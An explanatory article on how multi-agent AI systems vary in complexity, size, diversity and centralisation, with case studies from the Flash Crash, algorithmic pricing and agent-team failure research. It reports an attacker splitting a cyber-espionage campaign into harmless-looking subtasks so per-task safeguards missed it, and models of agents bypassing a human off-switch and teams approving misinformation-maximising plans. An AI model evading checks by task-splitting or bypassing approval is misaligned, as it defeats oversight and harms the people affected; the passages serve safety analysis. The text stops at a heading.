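# Four architectural dimensions of multi-agent AI systems: complexity, size, diversity and centralisation

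## What a multi-agent AI system is and the four ways its build can vary

A multi-agent AI system is a set of two or more AI agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. The environment may be a folder of program code, an office calendar, a stock exchange or the open web. Computer scientists have studied such systems since the 1980s, at first with robots and fairly simple programs. Many recent systems use large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text, code or commands in response to instructions. Two systems that run the same model can behave very differently if their builders chose different numbers of agents, gave them different instructions or connected them differently. These choices fall along four dimensions: complexity, size, diversity and centralisation.

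### The agent and its loop

A language model alone turns one text into another. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools it has, and observes the outcome. It also divides the surrounding software into two parts. The harness keeps the loop going by translating the model's output into actions and the results back into input, and it can pause for a person's approval. The scaffold gives the model particular tools, memory stores and services. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without a loop as an agent, so a chatbot that answers once and stops does not qualify.

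Take an agent with the task of repairing a program. It runs a test, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the test again. Its tenth action depends on what came back after the ninth. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this as three equations:

αₜ = π(hₜ)

oₜ = E(αₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

Here h is the agent's history, which starts with the task description. The language model supplies the decision function π, which maps that history to an action α. The environment E returns an observation o, and the software appends the action and the observation to the history (⊕ means "append"). It cuts the text when the history grows too long for the model to read at once. Each running copy of a model, with its own instructions and history, is an instance. A thousand instances of one model are therefore a thousand agents, each with a different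 h.

The middle equation is a simplification because it makes the observation depend only on the agent's own action. In a shared environment, other agents also change what E returns. For example, if one agent renames a file, another agent's search for the old name finds nothing, and the second agent then behaves differently even though no agent sent a message.

### The formal description of a system

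Kim and colleagues represent an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E the environment they share, C the communication topology and Ω the orchestration policy. The system is single-agent if A contains one agent and multi-agent if it contains more.

The topology C is the pattern of who can send information to whom, and a graph describes it well: the agents are points, and an arrow from one to another means that the second sees the first one's output. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between agents, uses this notation for chains, rings, stars, trees and complete graphs in which every pair has a link. Kim and colleagues work with four patterns:

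- Independent: every agent hands its result to an aggregator, and no agent hears from another.
- Centralised: an orchestrator, the component that divides the task and combines the results, exchanges messages with each worker.
- Decentralised: every agent can exchange messages with every other.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, and some workers also have direct links.

The independent pattern is a borderline case. Reid and colleagues require that agents be able to affect what the others do or know. Agents that only submit separate results don't meet this requirement unless they also interact through a shared environment, for example by editing the same files.

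Ω is the set of rules for running the work. These rules cover how to combine the agents' outputs (by vote, for instance), whether the orchestrator may overrule a worker, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and when to stop. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing the work). The same topology can be used with quite different policies. In a star, for example, the central agent may assign every task or only forward messages.

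### Early taxonomies

Roboticists were classifying groups of machines in this way three decades ago. Dudek, Jenkin and colleagues published a first scheme in *Taxonomy for swarm robots* (1993), and the fuller *A taxonomy for multi-agent robotics* (1996) has seven axes: the number of robots; the range, topology and bandwidth of their communication; how quickly the group can rearrange itself; the computing ability of each robot; and composition, meaning how alike the robots are. Size, ability and composition apply to language-model agents almost unchanged. A competing taxonomy by Cao and colleagues has a separate axis for centralisation, but Dudek and colleagues gave less weight to whether a group has a single controller and treated it as a mixture of topology and rearrangement.

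Stone and Veloso (2000), in *Multiagent Systems*, use two main dimensions: how much the agents differ and how much they communicate. These give four combinations, and their survey proceeds from identical agents that exchange no messages to varied agents that do. They also describe a 1987 scheme by Decker that included the distribution of control, but that dimension covered both whether agents form a team or a hierarchy and whether they help or compete with one another.

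*Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025), a survey of current agents, contrasts homogeneous with heterogeneous agents, centralised with decentralised communication, and flat with hierarchical organisation. It also includes cooperation and learning, so the four dimensions here do not cover every way systems vary.

### What the four dimensions mean and how to measure them

**Complexity** is the most ambiguous of the four terms because it can describe the agents or their interaction. An agent is complex if it can do many difficult things. An interaction is complex if each agent's action quickly and strongly changes what the others do, which engineers call coupling. Either can occur without the other. Ten highly capable coding agents that work on ten unrelated programs hardly interact. Conversely, Dudek and colleagues prove that an unlimited row of very simple machines, each with a fixed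 number of internal states and able to read only its neighbours' states, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. The row's power comes from the links between its machines, each of which stores one square of the Turing machine's tape.

An agent's ability is the easier half to measure. Kim and colleagues use an Intelligence Index, a composite of test scores in reasoning, coding and knowledge. Reid and colleagues reproduce a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The chart rates each model by the length of task it completes with 80% success, measured in working time for a human professional. Both scales rate a model with a particular set of tools, and a different harness can change the result.

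Kim and colleagues measure coupling by message density, the number of messages between agents per reasoning turn. This is easy to count from a log, but it is only weak evidence of influence, because an agent may ignore a hundred messages and a single edit to a shared file may redirect every agent. A more direct test would be to alter one agent's output and record how many of the other agents' later actions change, and how soon. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications*, give a reason to track the effect beyond an agent's immediate neighbours: if agent A depends on B and B depends on C, then settling a problem between A and B has to involve C.

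**Size** is the number of agents, n, which can change during a task if agents can start helpers. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) allows for fully dynamic systems in which roles, relationships and the number of participants all change over time. A useful record would give at least the largest number of instances running at once and the total started during the task. Dudek and colleagues add that size matters relative to the task. They call a group effectively infinite when it has enough robots to fill the whole search area, which takes far fewer robots for a room than for a forest.

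**Diversity** is the degree to which agents differ. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a system as heterogeneous if at least two of its agents run on different language models. Schneider's broader definition also includes agents that share a model but have different instructions. Agents can also differ in their goals, information, tools and owners. It is important to specify which difference is meant, because five copies of a model may act as programmer, tester, critic, manager and client and still share every gap in what the model learned.

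Shannon entropy measures the spread of models within a system: H = −Σ pₘ log₂ pₘ, where pₘ is the share of agents that run model m. If all agents run the same model, H is 0; with four models in equal shares, it is 2. Kim and colleagues instead measure behaviour with a redundancy rate, which turns each agent's output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averages the similarity between those lists. A high value means that the agents produce much the same content, but it doesn't show whether they agree because the answer is obvious or because they share a mistake.

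**Centralisation** is the share of decisions and messages that pass through one component. The two shares can differ. Schneider rightly counts communication through a shared message pool as centralised, but the pool makes no decisions. A careful description therefore needs both the fraction of messages that go through the busiest component and the fraction of assignments and approvals that it makes.

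Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, represent the dimension as a number, d, from 0 to 1. At d = 0, a central controller receives the whole request, plans the work, picks workers and reviews their results. At d = 1, the request goes to a network of peers, where whichever agent holds it may carry it out, split it or forward it. For values in between, a coordinator divides the request into units and sends each unit to the peers with probability q. Up to d = 0.5, the units are small and q = 2d; above 0.5, they are larger and q = 2d − 1. So 60% of the small units should go to the peers at d = 0.3, and 60% of the larger ones at d = 0.8.

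The dial is useful for experiments but awkward as a measure for comparing systems. At d = 0.5 every unit of work goes to the peers, but at d = 0.51 only 2% of units do, because the formula switches to larger units and restarts the share near zero. At every setting between the two ends, a coordinator also divides the work and assembles the result. The amount of work a system delegates and the size of the pieces are separate properties, so one number cannot rank systems by both.

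A system can also be so centralised that it is no longer multi-agent. Stone and Veloso point out that if every part sends what it perceives to one process and receives its actions from that process, there is only one agent, however many bodies it has. Systems with an orchestrator of language-model agents are usually less centralised than this, because the orchestrator hands over a task and the worker runs its own loop.

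### Central direction and single ownership

Who owns a multi-agent system is a separate question from whether a single controller directs it, and the expression S = (A, E, C, Ω) has no term for the owner. A company can run a thousand agents as peers, with no orchestrator, and still own all of them and the machines they run on. One scheduling program can also direct agents that belong to twenty firms.

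Stone and Veloso give the example of a company that makes tyres and buys its lug nuts from another company. One program could in principle plan production for both, but neither firm is likely to hand its internal information and control to the other's designer, so each builds its own agent. Separate ownership explains why there are two agents, but not whether they bargain as equals or both take orders from a common planner. Reid and colleagues therefore classify deployments by whether one organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or no common authority governs the agents, and this classification is separate from the four dimensions.

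### Designed and effective architecture

A diagram of a system shows the architecture its builders intended. The effective architecture is how the agents actually communicate and divide the work. It can come to differ from the intended one in ordinary ways, such as when agents leave a channel unused, pass information through a shared folder that nobody thought of as a channel, or start helpers that weren't in any plan.

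Reading the logs reveals a system's effective architecture. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this for a team of four agents and a final collecting step that worked through a small arithmetic problem about painting rooms. The "math solver" and the "mathematical analyst" received only the question. The "programming expert" also received the analyst's output, and the "inspector" received the outputs of the analyst and the programmer. Only the final step received the math solver's work, so the inspector, whose title suggests a check on the whole team, received just two of the three answers.

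Peng and colleagues likewise report both the target share q of units assigned to the peers and the actual share, which can differ because units are assigned at random. They also count how often each type of agent did some of the work. This gives a distribution P for one set of runs and Q for another, which they compare using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2, where H is the same entropy as above. The divergence is 0 if the division of labour was identical and 1 if the two sets of runs had no type of agent in common. The same method could also compare a design with a log, if the designers had written down which agents were supposed to do what.

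### Four systems on the four dimensions

Four kinds of system show how far apart the dimensions can lie. The entries are rough and describe typical cases.

| System | Ability of each agent | Coupling | Number | Diversity | Centralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant with a few helpers | High and general | Moderate, through the main agent and the code | About 2 to 10 | Low: usually one model, different subtasks | High |
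| Large research swarm | High and general | Moderate to tight, through shared files and messages | Hundreds or thousands | Low: mostly copies of one model | Varies: one planner, peers, or both |
| Trading programs on an exchange | Narrow | Tight and very fast, through prices | Hundreds or more | Different owners and code, similar goals | No common director, but all orders pass through the exchange |
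| Open network of personal agents | Uneven | Mostly loose | No fixed limit | Different owners and instructions, perhaps few models | Low |

The coding assistant is already an everyday product. Reid and colleagues note that commercial coding agents start workers to handle parts of a task in parallel. They also describe consumer agents such as OpenClaw, which pursue a private user's open-ended requests and have begun to become customers of other firms' services. Most trading programs are older and simpler than these agents and contain no language model. The table includes them because they act in a loop, react to one another, and clearly separate the two halves of centralisation.

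Each dimension is a matter of degree. Dudek and colleagues described a continuum of designs, from independent robots that exchange information only in pairs to remote-controlled limbs of what is really one machine. The dimensions also interact, so a builder cannot change one without affecting the others. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about its own list of design dimensions, which are hard to study separately. Size and centralisation show this most clearly. An eleventh worker under an orchestrator adds one two-way link, while an eleventh peer in a fully connected group adds ten. A group of a thousand peers has 499,500 possible links, compared with a thousand for the same number of workers under an orchestrator. If the thousand agents never exchange a message or touch the same file, they are a thousand separate systems.

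## Simple and complex: what the agents can do and how tightly they interact

An agent's ability and how tightly it is coupled to other agents create different problems. Very simple programs can cause a crisis if they react to one another quickly enough, and a team of highly capable agents can fail because one of them left a constraint out of an instruction. Two cases of simple programs show the effects of coupling almost in isolation.

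### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The official findings, published that September, came from staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets.

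At 2:32 p.m. a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, put their value at over $4 billion. The program's only rule was to keep selling at 9% of the volume that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them to one another. According to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 but ended up with only about 200 more than they had at the start. Each resale counted as volume, so the rule made the first program sell faster. *Positive Feedback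 and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this loop as the core of the event. If each contract the program sells leads to T trades in the next minute, including the sale itself, and all other trading is ignored, the rule requires 0.09T further sales. The selling therefore dies away if T is below about 11 and grows if T is above it.

Other programs profited from price gaps between markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall in prices to the stock market. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

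CME Group (2010), which runs that exchange, objected that the order was only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it ran. Those figures are compatible with the official account, because they leave out the trades that other programs made in response. Chilton also concluded that there was no single culprit. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, in the same market and on the same day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. How much each factor contributed remains in dispute, but the coupling between the programs is much clearer. Each program's trades changed what the others did within seconds, even though the programs sent orders to an exchange and no messages to one another. Kim and colleagues' message density would therefore be zero.

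### Pricing programs that learned to charge more

The Flash Crash programs followed fixed rules. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied programs that learn. In their basic simulation, two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment in every period. Each firm uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much profit each choice should bring in each situation. The situation here is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and the table has 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates one entry:

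Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the situation, p the price the program chose, π the profit it earned and s′ the new situation. The maximum runs over the prices p′ that the program could charge next, α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets the weight of future profits. The program usually picks the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries a random one, with random choices becoming rarer over time.

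Calvano and colleagues measured average profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a monopolist would earn. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9, although they could not exchange messages and had not been told to cooperate. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices again over several periods. The program that was forced to undercut usually lost more profit than it gained. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together.

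That conclusion now looks doubtful, although the finding of high prices holds up. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeats the experiment and confirms that the one-period cut loses money in 92% of pairs. It then freezes one program's strategy and calculates the best response to it. That response raises profit by 17.5% on average, so undercutting would have been profitable if the programs had found the right way to do it. Frozen programs from separate runs also lost 80% of their coordination when the researchers paired them, because each original pair had settled into a habit that worked with one particular partner.

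The result also depends on how the programs learn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes earlier simulations in which programs that learn only from the prices they charge stay close to monopoly prices, while programs that also estimate what other prices would have earned end up at competitive ones. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that enough random experimentation removes the effect, and that there is little evidence of firms using Q-learning much for pricing. Slow learning is another obstacle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that learning takes about a million steps, or 114 years at one price change an hour, though it finds that more advanced algorithms learn much faster in some runs.

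Real markets give some indirect support. *Learning to Charge More* cites evidence on petrol stations, where pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. This suggests that the software softened competition and did not just predict demand better. Language-model agents have also kept prices high in simulated markets.

### When interaction becomes hard to manage

Three older theories, none of them about AI, help to explain why some systems of interacting parts stay manageable and others do not.

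The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), called a system nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. His example is a building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out quickly within each room and slowly across the building. Over an hour, an engineer can study one room and ignore the rest. Over several days the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperature. Ten coding agents that each work on their own module and merge their code once a day have this structure, so a person can review each module separately and then review the merge. If all ten edit the same files every minute, their work no longer divides into parts that can be reviewed separately.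 In the Flash Crash, traders who bought futures and sold shares linked the two markets so strongly that they no longer behaved as separate groups.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, developed his theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Normal Accidents* (1984) rates systems on two properties. Interactive complexity is high if the parts can affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot quickly understand. Coupling is tight if each step follows the last with no time to pause or improvise. For Perrow, a university is complex but loosely coupled, because its departments affect one another in unexpected ways but there is time to correct most mistakes. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argues that such a plant will sooner or later have a serious accident however careful its staff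 are.

This creates a dilemma for oversight, because unexpected interactions call for people on the spot who can use their judgement, whereas tight coupling calls for central control and fixed procedures that staff follow immediately. Critics of Perrow replied that some organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, run dangerous systems for years with few accidents. His ratings also rest on judgement rather than measurement. Even so, they raise the practical question of whether an error in a given multi-agent system can spread before a person has time to read about it.

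Robert May, a physicist who became an ecologist, gave a mathematical answer in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972). He imagined n components, each of which returns to its resting state after a small disturbance if left alone. Each component affects any other with probability C (here a share of possible links, not the topology C of the previous section). The strength of each effect is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, on a scale where a component's own pull back to rest equals 1. For large n, the whole system almost certainly returns to rest if

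σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly does not if the left side is greater than 1. The square root appears because each component receives about nC random pushes that partly cancel. With σ = 0.1 and C = 0.5, the condition becomes √(0.5n) < 10, so the limit is n = 200. Doubling the strength of the interactions to 0.2 lowers the limit to 50, while halving the share of links raises it to 400.

May's limit of 200 assumes random interactions, and those between AI agents usually aren't random, so it is not a safe headcount for them. Builders choose which agents can message each other. Copies of one model also tend to react in the same way, so their pushes add up where random ones would cancel. If the average push is μ instead of zero, stability also requires roughly nCμ < 1. An average of 0.02 then cuts the limit in the example from 200 to 100. On the other hand, May noted that arranging the interactions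 in blocks can make a system more stable, which fits Simon's argument. The limit is also hard to apply to a team of coding agents because the team's job is to change the code, so it has no resting state to return to. A strong reaction to one message may be the right response to an important discovery.

### Failures in teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent can misread its instructions or declare unfinished work complete, which a pricing table cannot do. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues such failures in the widely used Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six expert annotators studied seven popular frameworks on over 200 tasks. They noted what went wrong without starting from a fixed list, then sorted their notes into 14 failure modes. Annotators who labelled the same records separately agreed closely, with a Cohen's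 kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model then applied the labels to 1,642 records.

| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
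| Checking of results | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These are shares of the labelled failures, so they don't measure how likely a system is to fail. They also depend on the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier version of MAST, based on about 200 records, in which misalignment between agents accounted for 36.9% of labelled failures, though the three categories ranked in the same order. The bigger limitation is that the systems ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may fail less often or in other ways.

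Some failures, such as formatting errors, probably become less common as models improve. When *MASLab* (2025) ran the AgentVerse framework on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, more than half of the failures on two of three tests occurred because the model couldn't list agents in the format the software required.

Other failures come from the way agents treat one another's work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team that dropped a correct minority view because other agents criticised it. The paper also describes a chain of agents in which the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trace many failures to agents that pursue a stand-in for the real goal. Better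 models do not guarantee better teams either. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents often add little once a single agent does well on a task.

The kinds of failure change when agents have different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares its list of failures with MAST, which covers systems whose agents share an orchestrator and workspace. It finds that lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps, which together make up 20.7% of the MAST failures, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures appear instead, which can occur only when agents have separate owners or private information.

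### Why testing each agent does not certify the group

Suppose one agent can read a company's private files but cannot send anything outside, and another can send email but cannot read the files. Each would pass a test for leaking data on its own, but if the first can message the second, together they can leak the files. Anderson makes the general point in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group may lack properties that all its members share, and may have properties that none of them has.

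He cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to split a cyber espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other instances of Claude then carried out. The safeguards checked the tasks separately and missed the campaign. A group of agents can also fail in this way without an attacker. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers that all work as designed.

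Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove a result of this kind for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. They start with a single agent that can act without asking, wait for a person's approval or shut itself off. The agent does not know the action's value, u, to the person. Its belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person knows u but makes mistakes, and a larger β means more of them. The agent prefers to wait if

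|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

So an agent that is very unsure about the action has more to gain from asking, and an unreliable person makes asking less attractive.

Suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign under the same marketing manager. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ = β = 1. The limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other were off. If both campaigns run, they split a budget and their combined value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The table gives the value each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

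| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 shuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 shuts off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 does slightly better by switching to acting (0.41 against 0.39), because a manager with a free choice might run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10 against 0.03). Neither gains by going back to waiting, so both bypass the manager. No other combination of fixed choices is stable.

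A test of agent 1 alone misses this because it measures the value of the campaign by itself. If agent 2 is going to act, the relevant value is the difference agent 1's campaign makes, z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Under agent 1's beliefs, z has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit is now only 0.16, and the agent no longer waits.

The proof shows this can happen, but not how often it does. In the example, the numbers are close to the limit, the agents can override the off-switch, and they choose at the same moment without being able to talk to each other. Agrawal and colleagues say communication could make the problem better or worse. Language models also may not weigh expected values this way.

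*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers mainly at Anthropic, who gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a business on a problem that had led real companies to break the law, such as how a regional bank could raise its profits. In the other two, a software team built either a news recommender that could gain views by spreading misinformation or a system that could save money by leaving patients with sepsis untreated. Each task had separate scores for business results and ethics. For the consultancy tasks, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

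With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business but worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ethics scores were 0.48 lower in the consultancy, 0.15 lower in the sepsis task and 0.14 lower in the news task. Single agents refused more of the consultancy requests, but this explains only about 22% of the gap in that task. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals lower, at 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals.

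The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow parts, and an agent with only a financial forecast to write did not consider whether the whole plan was legal or fair. Agents that did raise concerns had little effect because others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent that had built a fairly balanced algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without pointing out the conflict.

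The gap varied by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it fell to 0.05 in the consultancy and 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini teams often failed at basic steps such as sending emails in the right format. The tasks deliberately set profit against ethics, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary office work. Still, the study shows that a good result from a single agent may not carry over to a team of the same agents.

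### The case for testing components first

There are still good reasons to begin with the individual agents. Faults are easier to find there, as the formatting errors in AgentVerse show, and a model that cannot produce the required format will cause trouble in any team. Testing agents individually also takes much less work than testing groups, because ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, too many to test in practice. The Opus 4.5 results are another reason, since replacing the model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings without any change to the organisation.

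Agrawal and colleagues themselves provide the strongest theoretical support. If the value of two actions together is u₁ + u₂, then z = u₁ and the comparison doesn't depend on the other agent. A group is then corrigible if and only if each member is, and the argument extends to any number of agents. Two agents that repair unrelated programs nearly meet this additivity condition.

Even a small interaction between agents can invalidate component tests. Suppose an agent must ask before taking any action it expects to be worth less than 0.5. It expects one action to be worth 0.4, but that action and another agent's together bring a bonus of 0.15. Its contribution is now worth 0.55 on average, so it acts without asking. A builder who relies on component tests therefore has to show that the agents hardly interact, which itself requires a test of the whole system.

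### What each kind of complexity requires of oversight

For simple, tightly coupled agents, the essential tools are accurate logs and automatic brakes. Nobody could have understood the Flash Crash while it was happening, and the official findings took almost five months. Investigators could reconstruct it only because the exchanges had recorded orders and trades with precise times. The five-second halt worked without anyone knowing the cause, because it depended on the state of the market rather than on a judgement about any one program.

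A circuit breaker on one market does not protect the others. After the E-Mini had begun to recover, many individual shares kept falling, and some sold for a penny. The SEC and the exchanges then introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which paused trading for five minutes if a price moved by 10% within five minutes. Such a rule requires something that can be measured continuously and a threshold that clearly indicates trouble. Prices that rise slowly to near-monopoly levels would never trigger it. To find out why those prices are high, a regulator would need to obtain copies of the pricing programs and run them against different partners, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* does.

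Teams of capable agents also need logs that connect the agents' records, because the ignored emails in the experiments by Shen and colleagues would look unremarkable in the record of any single agent. But these teams have no single measure equivalent to price on an exchange, so an automatic brake can stop only some problems, such as runaway spending or a sudden rise in the number of agents. The main safeguard before deployment is a test of the complete team, with its real tools, permissions and links, on tasks where the goal conflicts with a rule. Testers can also plant an error in one agent's output and see whether another agent catches it.

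Such tests are still rare. Anderson found in August 2026 that the only multi-agent evaluations in developers' published reports on their models were some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

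## From a few agents to thousands: what extra agents add and what they cost

Software can start another copy of an agent in seconds, so size is the easiest of the four dimensions to change. Some products now choose the number of agents for the user. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of an OpenAI model, can divide a problem among several agents. The developer Reece (2026) turned to it when some bug fixes were making no progress, and it started a few subagents to work on different parts of the problem. Forkast, a trade publication, contrasts this built-in approach with two others. Anthropic's Claude Code starts subagents that each have their own context. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for developers, favours handoffs, in which one agent passes the task to the next. Handoffs add agents but save no time, because only one agent works at a time.

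Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and providers charge by the token. Forkast reports that Sol Ultra has the same basic price as an earlier model, GPT-5.5, but uses tokens much faster. That is why Reece had never tried it before.

### What extra agents can add

The most obvious gain from extra agents is parallel work. Ten agents can finish ten separate one-hour pieces of a job in one hour, while a single agent would need ten. But if each piece depends on the result of the one before, ten agents still need ten hours. Most real jobs fall between these cases, so the gain depends on the task as much as on the number of agents.

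Extra agents also increase the total amount of text a system can hold in context. The newsletter Understanding AI suggests that dividing a task among agents could be a way around the limit of a single model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. If each window holds 200,000 tokens, fifty agents can hold 10 million, although no agent sees all of it. If a coordinator with the same window has to read a report from each agent, the reports can average at most 4,000 tokens. An agent that has filled its window must therefore compress what it has read to about 2% of its length, and it may not know which details matter to the others.

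An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how much information can be lost when it is divided among agents. Groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted between two options. The facts they shared favoured the worse option, while each decisive fact for the better option was known to only one agent. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Dividing material that fits in one context window can therefore lead to worse decisions. Extra context is valuable mainly when the material doesn't fit in one window, or when each part makes sense without the rest.

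Repeated attempts are the third gain. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and k attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.05, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and a hundred give over 99%. Extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to identify a correct answer, such as a test that a repaired program must pass. Without such a check, the user doesn't know which of the hundred answers to trust.

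The formula also fails if the same model keeps making the same mistake. For example, a model might solve half the problems in a set with probability 0.1 per attempt and never solve the other half. Its average success rate is again 0.05, but it will solve only about half the problems whether it makes a hundred attempts at each or a million.

### What communication and merging cost

If every agent can contact every other, the number of two-way channels is

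n(n − 1)/2

because each of the n agents has n − 1 possible partners, and this counts every pair twice. A star with n workers has only n channels. Ten agents therefore have 45 channels if all are connected and 10 in a star. A hundred agents have 4,950 and 100.

An unused channel takes almost no compute, so the number of tokens agents read is a better measure of communication load than the number of channels. If each of a hundred agents sends every other agent a 500-token message, each agent reads 49,500 tokens and together they read 4.95 million. In a star, the coordinator reads one such message from each of a hundred workers and sends one back to each, so the total read is only 100,000 tokens. The coordinator reads 50,000 of these itself, about as much as each agent in the fully connected group, and its load grows with every added worker.

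Many large systems use a shared forum, so each agent needs only one connection. But if every agent reads every post, the group reads as much as it would if each agent sent its messages to all the others. Agents can save tokens by reading selectively, at the risk of missing a post that affects their work. Kim and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a separate question, whether a group does better with a coordinator or as peers.

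Agents then have to combine their work. Two agents may have changed the same line of a program in different ways, or based their results on incompatible assumptions. Somebody has to notice the conflict, decide which version to keep and repair whatever depended on the discarded one. Agents may also duplicate each other's work, especially if they are copies of one model. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 of them each created a separate line of development with the same name.

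Shared equipment can also become a bottleneck, and extra agents then add mostly requests for access. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no separate way to coordinate. They started programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

### Ord's estimate of the speed-up

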